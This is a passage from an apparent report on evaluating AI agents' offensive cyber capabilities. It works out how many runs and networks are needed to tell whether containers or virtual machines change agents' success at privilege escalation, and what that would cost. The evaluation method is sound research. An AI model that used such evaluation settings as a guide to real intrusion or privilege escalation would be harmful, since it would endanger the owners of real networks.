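*n* is the number of runs on each substrate, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The formula gives 354 runs on each substrate, or 708 in total. Bjarnason and colleagues list a single run as enough to detect a 10-point difference, but each of their runs covers 500 tasks.

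Even if the two measured rates were equal, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 7 percentage points either way. Showing that the choice between containers and virtual machines changes the score by less than 2 or 3 points would take thousands of runs.

The tokens for 708 runs would cost about $119,000 at Zero Energy's median of $168 a run. With the small model and one-hour runs of the earlier cost example, the whole experiment would cost about $205, including the servers. But the agent has to succeed on some runs and fail on others. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed on Zero Energy, so testing it on an easier network would probably not show any difference between containers and virtual machines.

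#### Pairing across several networks

The result of an experiment on one network might not apply to others. With several networks, the evaluator can compare each network's score on containers with its score on virtual machines, so that differences in difficulty between networks largely cancel out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends such paired comparisons because they reduce noise without extra data.

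The full formula for the number of networks is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*ω*² + *σ*₁²/*K* + *σ*₂²/*K*) ÷ *δ*²

*K* is the number of runs of each network on each substrate, and *δ* is the difference to detect. *σ*₁² and *σ*₂² measure how much results vary between runs on the same network. *ω*² measures how much the substrate's effect varies between networks.

For average success rates of 30% and 40%, plausible values are 0.12 for *σ*₁², 0.15 for *σ*₂² and 0.018 for *ω*². These values are based on an assumed standard deviation of 30 points in success rates between networks and an assumed correlation of 0.9 between substrates, which means that a network that is hard on one substrate is usually hard on the other. With ten runs of each network on each substrate, the evaluator needs 36 networks, or 720 runs in total. If the container networks and the virtual-machine networks were unrelated, the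 evaluator would need 163 networks of each kind.

Testing on the 36 networks takes about as many runs as testing on the single one, and the result applies to a whole class of networks, but someone has to build all 36.

The 12 privilege escalation cases already exist as both containers and virtual machines. If the evaluator wants an answer only for those 12, *ω*² drops out of the formula, and the same values of *σ*₁² and *σ*₂² give 18 runs of each case on each substrate, or 432 in total. DeepSeek V3.2 would be a suitable model, because it succeeded in 52.5% of its attempts in the containers of Normann and colleagues. Each attempt cost about 1.5 cents, so the whole experiment would cost about $6.50 in model charges. The experiment would cover privilege escalation on single computers but not lateral movement.
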